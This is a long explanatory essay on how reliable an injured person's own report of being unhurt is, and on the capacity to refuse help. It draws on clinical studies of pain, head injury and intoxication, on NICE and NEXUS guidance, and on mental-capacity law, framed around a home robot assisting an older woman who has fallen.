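The best-known figures come from the American anaesthetist Henry Beecher, who questioned 215 seriously wounded soldiers in Italy in 1943 and 1944, according to The Conversation's *Emotions affect how pain feels, as soldiers know only too well*. Beecher chose men with extensive soft-tissue damage, a compound fracture of a long bone, or a penetrating wound of the head, chest or abdomen (*Pain in men wounded in battle*, 1946). He questioned only men who were mentally clear and not in shock, so confusion does not explain their answers.

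The history website Points reports that 32% of the seriously wounded men had no pain when Beecher asked them, within 12 hours of the injury, and another 25% had only slight pain. The same article also says that more than 70% of soldiers said they had no pain, which doesn't fit with the 32%. The higher number may be the share who turned down pain relief. If so, the article has confused denying pain with refusing pain relief, much as the Lincolnshire ambulance forms did.

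Beecher thought the men were relieved to be leaving the fighting alive. He noticed that men with no pain from their wounds still objected to a clumsily placed needle, so they had not lost the ability to feel pain. Melzack and Wall used his soldiers as evidence in their 1965 paper on the gate-control theory of pain. They argued that the strength of an injury signal does not alone determine how much pain a person feels. They proposed that nerve cells in the spinal cord act like a gate, which signals from the brain can partly close so that less of the message from a wound gets through.

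People hurt in ordinary accidents, such as a fall in the kitchen, can also feel no pain at first, even though they have no battlefield to be glad to leave. Melzack, Wall and Ty (1982), in *Acute pain in an emergency clinic*, interviewed 138 patients who were alert, rational and coherent. They left out people with life-threatening injuries and people who were drunk, agitated or in shock. Fifty-one of the 138 (37%) said they had felt no pain when the injury happened. For most of them the pain began within an hour, but for some it took nine hours or more. None of these patients seemed pleased about being hurt, and they were mostly embarrassed at having been careless or worried about losing wages.

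Of the patients with injuries only to the skin, such as cuts and burns, 53% had a period without pain, compared with 28% of those with deeper injuries, including fractures, sprains and crushed tissue. A robot should worry more about the deeper injuries, so this is mildly good news. Still, if 28% of people with deep injuries feel nothing at first, the likelihood ratio for an immediate "nothing hurts" can't be lower than 0.28, even if every uninjured person says the same. The real figure for painless injuries is probably higher than 28%, because people who never felt pain had less reason to go to the clinic. The patients were also describing the moment of injury from memory.

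"Nothing hurts" is therefore stronger evidence an hour after a fall than a minute after it, because by then most of the people in the 1982 study whose pain was delayed would have started to feel it. Asking again immediately adds much less, because anything that made the first answer wrong is still present. If the woman is hiding a sore wrist to avoid a trip to hospital, she will probably hide it whether she is asked again now or in an hour.

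### Whether a trained observer does better

A person's own report only roughly halves the risk, and the evidence that paramedics are much better at judging whether someone is bleeding inside the skull is not very encouraging. Hon, Gaona and colleagues (2019), in *How Well Do Ems Providers Predict Intracranial Hemorrhage in Head-Injured Older Adults?*, asked ambulance crews in Sacramento County, California, to estimate each patient's chance of such bleeding. The 673 patients were 55 or older, with a median age of 75. All had a blow to the head and a later brain scan, and nearly three quarters had fallen from standing height or less. The scans found bleeding in 76 patients (11.3%).

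| Crew's estimate of the chance of bleeding | Patients | Bleeding on the scan | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | 265 | 17 (6.4%) | 0.54 |
| 1–5% | 201 | 18 (9.0%) | 0.77 |
| 5–10% | 92 | 7 (7.6%) | 0.65 |
| 10–50% | 90 | 23 (25.6%) | 2.7 |
| Over 50% | 25 | 11 (44.0%) | 6.2 |

When crews thought the chance was below 1%, it was actually 6.4%. Their lowest level of suspicion has a likelihood ratio of 0.54, almost the same as the 0.53 for "no pain" in Sweden. The match is partly a coincidence, because one ratio concerns bleeding and the other concerns any hospital admission. The crews' estimates also aren't separate evidence, because a paramedic who thinks a patient looks well has usually heard her say she is well. A robot therefore can't multiply the two ratios as if the patient's and paramedic's opinions were independent.

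Crews were much better at recognising bleeding than at ruling it out. Of the patients they thought more likely than not to be bleeding, 44% were. But more than half of the bleeds (42 of 76) were in patients to whom they had given a 10% chance or less. Hon and colleagues conclude that many of these patients looked well, a common problem in older people who have hit their heads.

The numbers would be lower in a kitchen, because the study left out anyone who didn't have a scan, and doctors presumably skipped scans for some of the patients who seemed least hurt. Almost half of the eligible patients had no recorded estimate from the crew, although the researchers found no important differences between them and the rest. A lower base rate would bring down the 6.4%, but it would not necessarily make paramedics better at telling who is bleeding. If paramedics can't do much better than a ratio of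 0.5 in person, a robot that judges from across the room that somebody "seems fine" should not put much weight on its impression.

### Which questions tell more than "are you hurt?"

Some questions are more useful because the answer can raise concern as well as reassure. Mason and colleagues report the risk of an adverse outcome for each of the four symptoms in patients on warfarin with a GCS of 15. They don't publish likelihood ratios, but approximate ones can be calculated from the percentages and patient totals.

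| Symptom | Risk if present | Risk if absent | Ratio if present | Ratio if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory loss | 14.1% | 2.9% | 3.5 | 0.63 |
| Blackout | 10.5% | 3.0% | 2.8 | 0.74 |
| Vomiting | 9.8% | 3.3% | 2.9 | 0.90 |
| Headache | 5.6% | 3.2% | 1.5 | 0.82 |

Memory loss is the most informative of the four, whether it is present or absent. If the woman can't remember falling, her risk of a serious head injury more than triples, and if she can, it falls by about a third. A headache is a weak sign, perhaps because so many people with harmless bumps have one. So the question most people would think of, "does your head hurt?", is probably the least useful of these.

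Multiplying the ratios for all four questions would be a mistake because the symptoms overlap. Someone who blacked out will usually have a gap in her memory too, so the second answer partly repeats the first. When Mason and colleagues analysed the four symptoms together, memory loss still went with about 3.5 times the risk, but the figures for vomiting and blackout fell to about 1.8 each. Multiplying the ratios for four reassuring answers gives a combined ratio of about 0.34, which would lower an alert patient's risk from 4.3% to 1.5%. The patients whose records ruled out all four symptoms actually had a risk of 2.1%, although that difference could be chance.

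Patients with more symptoms were at higher risk. Among those with a GCS of 15, adverse outcomes occurred in 9.0% of patients with one symptom, 13.5% of those with two, and 4 of the 15 with three. A quick question about symptoms was a better guide to risk in alert patients than a blood test of how slowly their blood clotted, which did not predict adverse outcomes.

Anyone can answer yes to "Do you remember the fall?", though. A woman who wants to avoid an ambulance may say yes automatically, and a woman who has lost a minute of her memory may not realise it. It is better to ask what she was doing just before she fell and how she ended up on the floor. The robot can compare her account with information it already has, such as whether the kettle was on or what she had said to it a few minutes earlier. This makes it harder to bluff, although people with dementia may fail the test after a harmless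 fall.

The robot can use the answer to "Did you hit your head?" mostly to choose which base rate to start from. Everyone in the warfarin study had a head injury, so its 5.9% does not apply to a woman who sat down hard on the floor without hitting her head. She could still have a broken hip, which none of the four symptoms would help the robot find. If a person can't say whether they hit their head, the robot can't assume that they didn't.

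Combining answers with a look at the patient works best. Hon and colleagues tested a list that included blackout or memory loss, vomiting, a GCS below 15, and visible injury above the collarbones, plus the standard criteria American crews use to identify serious trauma. Of the 79 patients with nothing on the list, only two were bleeding. That is a likelihood ratio of about 0.20, much closer to the 0.16 needed to bring a risk of 5.9% below 1%. But with only two cases, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.8, and the researchers tested the list on the same patients they had used to choose its items.

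Such a list also clears very few people. Of the 597 patients who were not bleeding, 520 had at least one item, most often, it seems, a visible mark on the head or face. A robot that accepted "I'm fine" only from people with nothing on the list would doubt nearly everyone who had hit their head, and it would be wrong about most of them.

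## Alcohol, head injury and other causes of unreliable self-report

People can report only the injuries they notice and remember, and a blow to the head can impair both attention and memory. Alcohol, dementia and severe pain elsewhere in the body can have a similar effect. The more often an impairment leads injured people to say they are uninjured, the closer the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule comes to 1, and the less a robot can learn from the answer.

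Suppose the ratio for "I'm fine" is 0.5 among clear-headed people. Now suppose that a share *m* of the injured are so impaired that they say it as often as the uninjured do. The ratio for the whole group becomes:

new ratio = (1 − *m*) × 0.5 + *m*

If half of the injured are impaired in this way, the ratio is 0.75. Hearing "I'm fine" then lowers the probability of injury from a base rate of 10% to 7.7%, compared with 5.3% if everyone is clear-headed. If all of the injured are impaired, the probability stays at 10%.

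If the woman in the kitchen has hit her head and can't say what day it is, the robot has reason to worry even if she insists that nothing hurts. Her confusion makes her words less reassuring and, unless she is always confused, raises the chance that she is injured.

### Memory loss and lack of awareness

After a head injury, some people are awake and talking but can't form lasting new memories, a condition called post-traumatic amnesia. They may hold a sensible conversation and then ask the same question again five minutes later. They may also have no memory of the minutes before the blow (retrograde amnesia), and so may honestly but wrongly say "I didn't hit my head."

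Asking the woman where she is may not reveal the problem, because she has lived in her house for years and can name the room without using any new memory. To test new memory, the robot would have to give her something to remember, such as three words, and ask for them several minutes later. NICE, which writes clinical guidance for the health service in England, covers such trouble in its current head-injury guideline (2023). It lists slow responses, difficulty finding words and poor short-term memory as symptoms of concussion, even in people with a normal Glasgow Coma Scale (GCS) score of 15. It also gives suspected continuing amnesia as a reason to admit someone to hospital.

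Brain damage can also leave a person unaware of her own impairment, which neurologists call anosognosia. In the classic example, a person whose left arm is paralysed by a stroke in the right half of the brain insists that the arm works. After head injuries, people more often overestimate their memory or judgement. Rewording the question won't help, because the person isn't hiding anything. Asking her to raise both arms or walk to the door is more useful, because the robot can then see the result.

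### The lucid interval

Some people with a serious head injury feel well for a time before they collapse. Doctors call this the lucid interval and associate it most closely with an epidural haematoma, a collection of blood between the skull and the brain's outer lining. The blow may stun the person or knock her out briefly before she recovers. Meanwhile a torn vessel, usually an artery, keeps bleeding. The skull can't expand, but at first some of the fluid around the brain moves out to make room, so the pressure stays low. Once there is no more room, the pressure rises quickly and the person can lose consciousness within minutes.

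During the interval, "I'm fine" may accurately describe how she feels, but its likelihood ratio for this injury could be close to 1.

Newspapers including the *New York Times* reported that the actress Natasha Richardson fell in 2009 during a lesson on a beginners' ski slope at Mont Tremblant in Quebec. According to the resort, she had no visible injury, seemed well and declined to see a doctor. An ambulance crew came but left without examining her. About an hour after the fall she developed a headache and went to hospital, and she died two days later. The New York medical examiner found that she died of an epidural haematoma caused by a blow to the head.

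A robot can't use this one case to estimate how often people are wrong when they say they are uninjured, because newspapers don't report on skiers who fall, say they are fine and turn out to be right. The case does show that a listener who accepted the skier's answer at the time of the fall could have had good reason to change their mind an hour later.

The same thing can happen with other kinds of bleeding. *Traumatic Intracranial Injury in Intoxicated Patients with Minor Head Trauma* (Easter, Haukoos and colleagues, 2013) describes a 57-year-old man who arrived drunk at a Denver emergency department after a blow to the head from a pool cue. He had a GCS of 15, but his condition worsened after admission, and a second scan showed that a bleed within his brain had grown substantially. Surgeons operated at once, but he was left severely disabled.

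Epidural bleeds are less common at 78 than at 45, because the brain's lining sticks more firmly to the skull with age. The woman is more likely to have a slower bleed beneath the lining, and she could feel well for days.

### Athletes who hide or miss a concussion

Research on athletes helps distinguish people who hide a head injury from people who don't recognise one. *Unreported Concussion in High School Football Players* (McCrea, Hammeke and colleagues, 2004) surveyed 1,532 American players with a confidential questionnaire at the end of a season. About 15% described having a concussion that season, and only 47% of those had told anyone at the time.

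Players who had kept quiet could give more than one reason. Of these players, 66% said they had not thought the injury serious enough to report, 41% had not wanted to miss a game, and 36% had not realised that it was probably a concussion. Concealment was common, but misjudging the injury was more common. The figures rely on the players' memories, which the injuries may have impaired, and the 15% excludes anyone who still hadn't recognised a concussion by the end of the season.

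A trip to hospital could threaten the woman's independence, much as a concussion threatens a player's place in the team. Clearer questions would help mainly with the other two reasons. If the robot asks whether she felt dazed, someone who doesn't count that as an injury might still say yes, but someone determined to stay at home can deny it too.

### What alcohol does to the evidence

Alcohol can dull the pain of an injury. It also causes slurring, poor balance, vomiting and gaps in memory, which can also be signs of a brain injury. Hoban's *Assessing for head injury in alcohol-intoxicated patients* describes this overlap as one of the main difficulties in treating such patients. An observer can therefore mistake drunkenness for an injury, or the reverse.

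Drunk patients do not seem much more likely than sober ones to have a brain injury. *Effect of intoxication among blunt trauma patients selected for head computed tomography scanning* (Bracken, Medzon and colleagues, 2007) analysed 13,728 American patients who had a head scan after an injury. The scans showed an injury inside the skull in 6.9% of the 3,356 intoxicated patients and 8.1% of the 9,752 sober ones. Doctors probably scanned drunk patients more readily, which would have lowered the rate for that group by including more people with little wrong with them.

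Doctors could not tell whether another 620 patients were intoxicated, and 28% of them had an injury. Presumably many of them were too badly hurt to assess. A robot that can't tell whether someone is drunk should not treat that uncertainty as reassuring.

The Denver study avoids much of the selection problem because every patient had a scan. Easter and colleagues enrolled 283 intoxicated adults with a GCS of 14 or 15. The typical patient was a man of about 40 whose blood alcohol was more than twice the legal driving limit. Because many patients couldn't give a reliable account of what had happened, the researchers required a visible mark on the head instead of relying on patients to say they had hit it. Twenty-three patients (8%) had a clinically important injury, one that would normally need admission or follow-up by a neurosurgeon.

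Likelihood ratios calculated from the Denver figures can be set beside those for the patients on warfarin in the previous section.

| Reassuring finding | Drunk patients in Denver | Patients on warfarin |
|---|---|---|
| GCS of 15 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| No vomiting | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| No memory loss | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| No blackout | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| No headache | 0.51 | 0.82 |

Among the Denver patients, 78% of those with an important injury were fully alert (a GCS of 15), as were 79% of those without one, so alertness did not help doctors tell the two groups apart. Gaps in memory were also a weaker sign of injury than in the warfarin patients, as one would expect if alcohol had caused some of them.

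Headache does not fit the pattern. Seven of the 23 patients with important injuries had no headache, compared with 156 of the other 260, so its absence halved the odds of injury. The risk among patients without a headache was 4.3%. Alcohol had evidently not stopped most of the injured from feeling pain or reporting it. But with only 23 injuries, the true likelihood ratio could plausibly be between about 0.27 and 0.95. The Denver and warfarin patients also differed in age, health and the outcome researchers counted, so the comparison can't show that asking about headache is more useful with drunk people than with sober ones. The result is still evidence that drunk people's reports of symptoms can be useful.

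A witnessed blackout was a better sign of injury than an unwitnessed one. Eight of the 23 injured patients had a witnessed loss of consciousness, compared with 33 of the other 260, so the rate was about 2.7 times as high among the injured patients. For unwitnessed blackouts, the ratio was about 0.9. A robot that was in the room when a person fell could serve as the witness.

#### Whether alcohol lowers the coma score

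The evidence is divided on whether alcohol lowers GCS scores. If it reliably did, an observer might reasonably ignore a slightly low score in someone who had been drinking. Easter and colleagues cite earlier research in which alcohol alone did not significantly reduce the score, and they warn doctors against blaming confusion or vomiting on drink. The review *Deadly Partners*, however, says that drunk patients can have a falsely low score. It cites a study in which severely intoxicated patients waited 151 minutes longer for a device that monitors pressure inside the skull.

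In *Effect of blood alcohol level on outcome of patients with traumatic brain injury*, Borovni Lesjak, Strnad and colleagues (2014) found an average first score of 5 in patients who had been drinking and 7 in those who had not. But the study had only 46 patients, all injured badly enough to need a breathing tube, so it is weak evidence about a person who is sitting up and talking.

Alcohol may also make the score less consistent. *Comparison of Prehospital Versus Arrival Glasgow Coma Scale Scores Among Trauma Patients* checked whether ambulance crews and hospitals placed patients in the same category of mild, moderate or severe. The two agreed in 85.9% of cases overall and in 78.2% of cases where the patient was intoxicated. Some of the disagreement could be because patients sobered up or got worse on the way to hospital.

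#### Why standard checklists can miss injuries

Easter and colleagues found that the Canadian CT Head Rule, a widely used checklist for choosing whom to scan, flagged only 16 of the 23 drunk patients with important injuries. Another checklist flagged 19. They had expected the checklists to work well in drunk patients because drunkenness itself would trigger many of the warning signs. One patient whom both checklists missed had a bleed large enough to push the brain to one side, although none of the missed patients needed surgery. In adults with minor head injuries generally, according to AAFP's *Useful Signs and Symptoms of Severe Intracranial Injury After Minor Head Trauma*, having none of the Canadian rule's warning signs lowers the chance of a severe injury to 0.31%, but a robot should not apply that figure to someone who has been drinking.

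A full examination was more reliable. Bracken and colleagues found an injury on the scan in only five of the 299 intoxicated patients who had normal neurological findings and no sign of a blow to the skull. That is a likelihood ratio of about 0.23, close to the best result for sober older patients in the previous section. As in the study of older patients, few people qualified, only about 9% of the intoxicated patients.

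Measuring a person's blood alcohol would not show whether their self-report is reliable. *The increasing burden of alcohol-related traumatic brain injury in older adults* describes a hospital registry that sorts patients by blood alcohol level into bands such as "stimulated" and "confused". But McNeilly and colleagues point out that no laboratory value can establish how intoxicated a person is. A heavy drinker may think clearly at a high level and may become delirious from withdrawal at a low one.

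Time is more helpful, because a drunk person sobers up while a person with an expanding bleed gets worse. *Safety of deferred CT imaging of intoxicated patients presenting with possible traumatic brain injury* describes how hospitals commonly postpone a scan until the patient sobers up, and the fear that this delays treatment for hidden bleeds. Easter and colleagues scan the patients who worry them most and watch the rest, then scan anyone who doesn't sober up as expected. Their patients wait under close observation with a scanner nearby. A person sleeping at home after drinking has neither, and sleep can look much like a loss of consciousness.

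Ambulance crews find such cases hard even when they suspect an injury. Danish crews interviewed for *Ethical challenges experienced by prehospital emergency personnel* (Bruun, Milling and colleagues, 2022) described a drunk patient on blood thinners who had a swelling on the forehead. They thought a doctor should see the swelling, but the patient disagreed and would not go to hospital. The next section covers whether a drunk person is able to refuse care.

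### Pain elsewhere and the rule for clearing the neck

A painful injury can draw attention away from a more dangerous one. A woman with a broken wrist may talk about nothing else and fail to mention a sore neck. Doctors call the broken wrist a distracting injury. Her silence about her neck is weaker evidence that it is uninjured than it would be if her wrist didn't hurt.

Emergency doctors have a well-tested rule that takes this into account. It comes from the National Emergency X-Radiography Utilization Study, or NEXUS, and it identifies patients who don't need an X-ray of the neck after a blow or fall. A patient must meet all five criteria:

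- no tenderness along the middle of the neck
- no neurological deficit, such as weakness or numbness in one part of the body
- normal alertness
- no intoxication
- no painful, distracting injury

The first two criteria describe what the doctor finds. The other three determine whether the doctor can trust an examination in which nothing hurts. If the patient is drunk, drowsy or in severe pain elsewhere, the rule requires an X-ray even if she says her neck is fine.

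*Validity of a set of clinical criteria to rule out injury to the cervical spine* (Hoffman and colleagues, 2000) tested the rule on 34,069 patients at 21 American centres. Imaging showed a neck injury in 818 of them. The rule identified all but eight, a sensitivity of 99.0%. The researchers classed the injuries of two of those eight patients as clinically significant, and one of the two had surgery.

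Meeting all five criteria has a likelihood ratio of about 0.08. It lowers the risk of a neck injury from 2.4% to 0.2%, a much larger drop than any from a patient's own report in the previous section. But only 4,309 patients, about one in eight, met every criterion, and almost all the others were X-rayed and turned out to have no neck injury.

A later study, summarised by NEJM Clinician, casts some doubt on the examination itself. It covered 534 patients at one trauma centre in 2004, all of whom had a CT scan, which shows fractures in more detail than an X-ray. Fifty-two had a broken neck, but the examination gave cause for concern in only 40 of them. The other 12 would be evidence against NEXUS only if they were also alert, sober and free of distracting injuries.

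A robot can't apply NEXUS, because it can't press on the neck to check for tenderness. But it could follow the same order of checks and make sure a person is alert, sober and not in severe pain before giving any weight to "my neck is fine". It should not improvise a test by asking the woman to turn her head. For people aged 65 and over with a suspected neck injury, NICE advises a scan before anyone tests how far the neck moves.

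### Dementia

Someone with dementia may forget a fall before the robot reaches her, or feel pain but be unable to say where it is. She may also misunderstand the question and answer "yes, I'm fine" to be polite. In each case her answer would be much the same whether or not she was hurt.

McNeilly and colleagues instruct ambulance crews not to record a lift assist and leave if a patient can't give a detailed account of a fall because of cognitive decline or an altered mental state, and there is any doubt about an injury or illness. The crew should recommend going to hospital instead. It has to treat the missing account as a gap in the evidence, even if the patient says that nothing is wrong.

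Confusion is also less informative in someone who is usually confused. NICE tells clinicians that a person with dementia or a learning disability may have scored below 15 on the Glasgow Coma Scale before the injury, and that they should find out the usual score where they can. A score of 14 may be normal for that person rather than a warning sign. When an observer can't rely on what someone says, behaviour becomes more important, such as whether they wince when they stand, hold one arm still, or won't put weight on a leg they walked on that morning.

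### What the NICE guideline says

NICE has separate advice for telephone helplines, whose staff can't touch or examine the caller. A robot's position is closer to theirs than to an ambulance crew's. NICE says helpline staff should send anyone with a head injury, other than a superficial one to the face, to an emergency department if they have any of the listed risk factors. These include a blackout, memory loss, a persistent headache, vomiting, unusual behaviour, current intoxication with drink or drugs, and treatment with a blood thinner other than aspirin alone.

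If the woman has hit her head and takes a blood thinner other than aspirin alone, a helpline following the guideline would advise her to go to hospital even if she felt perfectly well. Her denial of injury would remove some items from the list, but not her use of a blood thinner. The recommendation covers what to advise, and NICE links it to separate guidance on shared decisions and mental capacity.

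She would not necessarily have a scan at the hospital. If a patient on blood thinners has no other reason for a scan, NICE tells doctors only to "consider" one, for example if the risk is hard to assess or the patient might not come back if she got worse. This wording seems to reflect a change of view. NICE withdrew its quality standard on scans for people taking anticoagulants because its recommendations had changed, according to SPS's *Head injury*, a notice from the health service's pharmacy advisers. If she had blacked out or lost her memory, her age would be enough reason for a scan within eight hours of the injury.

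The guideline is stricter about alcohol. Clinicians may attribute a reduced level of consciousness to intoxication only after they have ruled out an important brain injury. A robot can't rule one out, so by that standard it should never conclude that a drowsy person who has hit her head is merely drunk.

Under the guideline, hospital staff also keep a close watch on people who seem well. They check a patient with a GCS of 15 every half hour for two hours, then hourly for four hours, then every two hours. They call for an urgent reassessment if the patient becomes agitated, has a worsening headache, keeps vomiting, moves one side of the face or body differently from the other, or drops a point on the GCS for at least 30 minutes. After discharge, a responsible adult should stay with the patient for the first 24 hours. A robot could keep to the timetable, but the checks include pupils, blood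 pressure and blood oxygen, and NICE reserves them for trained professionals. If nobody can watch an injured person at home, NICE sees that as a reason to consider sending her to hospital, even if she has no other risk factor.

### Signs a robot could see or hear

The warning signs that a robot could see or hear for itself all have other possible causes.

| Sign after a fall | Other things that could cause it |
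|---|---|
| She asks the same question again | Dementia, or deafness if she didn't hear the answer |
| Her speech is slurred | Alcohol, an old stroke, Parkinson's disease, missing dentures |
| Her answers are slow, very short or off the point | A second language, deafness, infection, low blood sugar |
| She walks unsteadily | Alcohol, arthritis, an old stroke, a painful hip |
| She can't remember the fall | Dementia, alcohol, a faint or seizure that made her fall |

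The robot can test some of these explanations. If she may not have heard, it can face her, speak more slowly or show the question on a screen. If English is her second language, it can ask again in her first, since people under stress may find a second language harder. On the checklist by McNeilly and colleagues, ambulance crews record the patient's main language and whether they used an interpreter. Without these steps, a robot could call an ambulance for a woman whose only problem was a flat hearing-aid battery, or accept "fine" from someone who hadn't understood the question.

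The other causes in the table also call for concern, because low blood sugar and infection need treatment. Slurred speech left by a stroke ten years ago is harmless in itself, but slurring can also come from a new stroke, which is an emergency and could explain why the person is on the floor.

A robot that passes its observations to a nurse or a relative would do better to describe them than to score them. It could report, for example, that the person asked twice what time it was and held on to the counter while walking. Scoring these observations would not make them much more reliable. *Emerging Eye-Based Diagnostic Technologies for Traumatic Brain Injury* cites a study in which two doctors scored the same patients on the Glasgow Coma Scale within five minutes of each other and disagreed on at least one part of the score in 68% of cases.

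The most useful comparison is with how she was before the fall. An old stroke can explain the slurring only if she also slurred her words yesterday. A robot that knows her usual speech can check this.

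## The capacity to refuse help

The woman in the kitchen has also said "don't call anyone." The weight of that refusal depends on her decision-making capacity. Clinicians judge capacity by how a person reaches a decision, so she can have capacity even if they disagree with her decision or she is wrong about her injuries.

### The four abilities

The checklist by McNeilly and colleagues gives ambulance crews sample questions for each of the four abilities that make up capacity. The last column below adds answers from the kitchen example that would raise doubt about the person's capacity.

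| Ability | What it involves | What the crew asks | An answer that would raise doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Understanding** | Taking in what may be wrong and what the options are | What medical problem are you having? What are we proposing to do? | She can't say why anyone is worried, a minute after hearing the explanation. |
| **Appreciation** | Seeing how the facts apply to her own future | What could happen to you if you accept, and if you decline? | She agrees that old people can bleed inside the skull, but says she is 30. |
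| **Reasoning** | Reaching the choice rationally | Why don't you want to go? What matters most to you in deciding? | She says the ambulance crew are impostors. |
| **Expressing a choice** | Stating a clear and consistent decision | Given what we have discussed, what would you like to do? | She says no, then yes, then no again. |

These questions test capacity only after somebody has explained the risk. If nobody has told the woman that a painless head injury can be dangerous, her failure to mention it shows a lack of information, which an explanation can fix, rather than a lack of capacity.

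The reasoning test is also easy to misuse. Patrick (2025), who directs an ambulance service in Texas, points out in *According to Which Criteria Should a Return EMS Trip of Long Duration* that the test concerns a patient's ability to give reasons. Patients may still make choices that a clinician finds unreasonable. For example, "I know I might be bleeding, but I'd rather take my chances at home" is a good answer.

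### What capacity is not

In American usage, capacity differs from competence, which is a judge's ruling. Joynt and Schwarz (2026), in *Admission to intensive care*, describe competence as static and covering whole areas of decision-making, whereas clinicians assess capacity afresh for each decision. Even if a court put the woman's daughter in charge of her mother's money, the woman might still be able to refuse an ambulance. English law also uses "capacity" for the legal test.

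Patrick says that ambulance training often stops at checking whether patients are alert and oriented, which he considers too narrow a test of capacity. A woman who gives her name, address and the day of the week may still not grasp that a warning applies to her, while a man who has lost track of the date may understand very well what an ambulance is for.

A person can have the capacity to refuse help even if she can't reliably report her own injuries. Suppose a woman has a slow bleed inside her skull but feels well and says she is uninjured. The robot explains the danger. She replies that her husband spent his last month in hospital, that she would rather take the risk, and that she will ring her daughter if she gets a headache.

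Suppose a neighbour with advanced dementia has slid off a chair onto a thick rug. He correctly says he is unhurt, but he can't weigh whether to accept help. He refuses it because he expects his mother home any minute to pick him up.

A blow to the head can damage both a person's ability to recognize an injury and their capacity to refuse help. If the woman keeps asking the same question, the robot has reason to doubt both her denial of injury and her refusal.

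### Where the law starts

In England and Wales, section 1 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* requires others to assume that she has the capacity to decide unless someone establishes that she lacks it. They may not treat her as unable to decide merely because her decision is unwise, and they must first take all practicable steps to help her decide. The Act's official commentary gives examples of such help, including a comfortable setting and an expert who can help her express her views. A robot could start by fetching her hearing aids and letting her sit down.

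LAG's *An overview of the Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a chapter in a legal handbook, lists the abilities the Act requires as understanding the relevant information, retaining it, weighing it and communicating a decision. Post-traumatic amnesia mainly threatens retention, but under the Act someone who can retain the information only briefly may still be able to decide.

If she lacks capacity, anyone acting for her must do so in her best interests and consider less restrictive options. That might mean asking her daughter to come over instead of calling an ambulance.

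American discussions usually start from *Schloendorff v. New York Hospital*, a 1914 decision by New York's highest court. Mary Schloendorff said she had agreed only to an examination under ether, and that surgeons had removed a tumour against her instructions. She lost because the court held that a charitable hospital was not liable for what its surgeons did. But Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that every adult of sound mind has a right to decide what happens to their own body. According to McNeilly and colleagues, many later decisions about medical consent rely on that passage.

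Cardozo made an exception for emergencies in which the patient is unconscious and surgeons must operate before they can obtain consent. That exception does not cover a conscious woman who has just said no. McNeilly and colleagues describe another exception for patients who threaten themselves or others, which clinicians use when someone is suicidal.

Maryland's ambulance protocol shows how crews apply such principles in practice. Under MIEMSS's *Patient-Initiated Refusal of EMS* (2026), which the state's emergency medical agency released in July, crews must offer everyone an assessment, including people who didn't make the call themselves. They then check three things:

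- whether the patient is alert
- whether she knows who and where she is, the time, and what has happened
- whether she can exercise judgement

To test her judgement, the crew explains its concerns, asks her to describe her condition as she understands it, and checks that she knows how it could get worse.

A patient who passes all three checks may refuse examination, treatment or transport. If she also has a warning sign, such as a head injury with a blackout, the crew must consult a hospital doctor, who should help her see how serious her condition is and try to persuade her to go to hospital. But if alcohol, low blood sugar, a head injury or dementia continues to impair her judgement, the crew must take her to hospital and involve the police.

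Another of MIEMSS's criteria is harder to reconcile with a right to make unwise decisions. It applies when severe illness or injury has impaired someone's judgement so much that a reasonable, capable person would seek more care. Comparing the person with a reasonable one comes close to treating the refusal itself as evidence of incapacity.

Other American states give crews less guidance. *Current Emergency Medical Services Systems Approaches to Refusal of Assessment, Treatment* (Barghout, Lachs and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the 34 state protocols that were publicly available in June 2024. Eight had no guidance on refusals. Only three, from Arizona, North Carolina and West Virginia, covered all four abilities. Twenty included an instruction to involve a doctor in at least some refusals.

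### When capacity is in doubt

Guidance conflicts most sharply about people whose capacity is uncertain, many of whom have been drinking. McNeilly and colleagues say that alcohol or drugs do not automatically remove capacity, but in the same passage they advise clinicians to restrain and hold intoxicated patients who lack capacity "or whose capacity is in question." Taken literally, this means that doubt about an intoxicated patient's capacity is enough reason to hold them.

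Under the English Act, whoever claims that a person lacks capacity must show that this is more likely than not. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 30% chance that a drunk man can't weigh the risk of a head injury. His capacity is in question, so the American advice would be to hold him, but he would still count as capable under the Act.

The two approaches are a little closer in practice. McNeilly and colleagues want crews to assess the patient thoroughly, consult a doctor by phone if they are unsure, and do what they think is best for the patient only if they remain unsure. The English Act protects carers who take reasonable steps to check capacity, reasonably believe that the person lacks it, and act in her best interests. But carers still need more than a doubt about her capacity to reasonably believe that she lacks it.

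American crews may also have a legal incentive to transport when they are unsure. McNeilly and colleagues say that courts tend to favour clinicians who acted in good faith for the patient, and to rule against clinicians when capacity was uncertain. Their sources are a 1984 textbook and a 1979 summary of tort law, so this is a lawyer's generalisation, not a count of recent cases. They also warn that courts can judge a crew just as harshly for taking a capable patient against his will.

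The Danish crews interviewed by Bruun and colleagues described men who were almost too drunk to look after themselves. One crew member said they might stand by with their arms crossed, and take the man to hospital if he fell and knocked himself out. To take the drunk patient with the swollen forehead against his will, they would have had to call a psychiatrist and, as one of them put it, declare him insane. They disliked both options, and a robot that can only accept a refusal or call an ambulance would have the same problem.

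Patrick suggests judging intoxication from how a person walks, speaks, thinks and handles everyday objects such as a phone. But an unsteady walk is only a reason to ask more questions. A man who staggers but explains why a head injury is dangerous and asks a friend to stay the night has shown more capacity than one who walks straight but can't explain the danger.

### Capacity that returns

Some people lose capacity and regain it within minutes. Sugar can restore a person with diabetes whose blood sugar has dropped, and the drug naloxone can wake someone who has overdosed on opioids. McNeilly and colleagues say that crews must then respect the patient's refusal, even if the recovery may be temporary. If the patient loses capacity again while the crew is still there, the crew may presume consent and resume treatment.

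Patrick discusses a fictional patient who wakes after naloxone, says "I'm fine now" and refuses to go to hospital because he fears a drugs charge. After an earlier refusal, the same crew had to return a couple of hours later because he had got worse. Patrick cites evidence that people who refuse transport after naloxone are more likely to overdose again. He still thinks crews should respect a refusal from a patient who has capacity, and that they should come back if someone calls again, even if the patient has signed a refusal.

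If the woman in the kitchen had low blood sugar, the robot could bring her juice and ask again once she was thinking clearly. It should give more weight to her second answer than to anything she said while confused. It could also ask her then what she would like it to do if she becomes confused again.

### How well people judge capacity

Many records of refusals do not show whether anyone assessed capacity. McNeilly and colleagues cite a conference abstract in which 32% of refusals had no documentation of the patient's capacity or of conditions that could have impaired it, such as drinking. Some crews may have assessed capacity without recording it.

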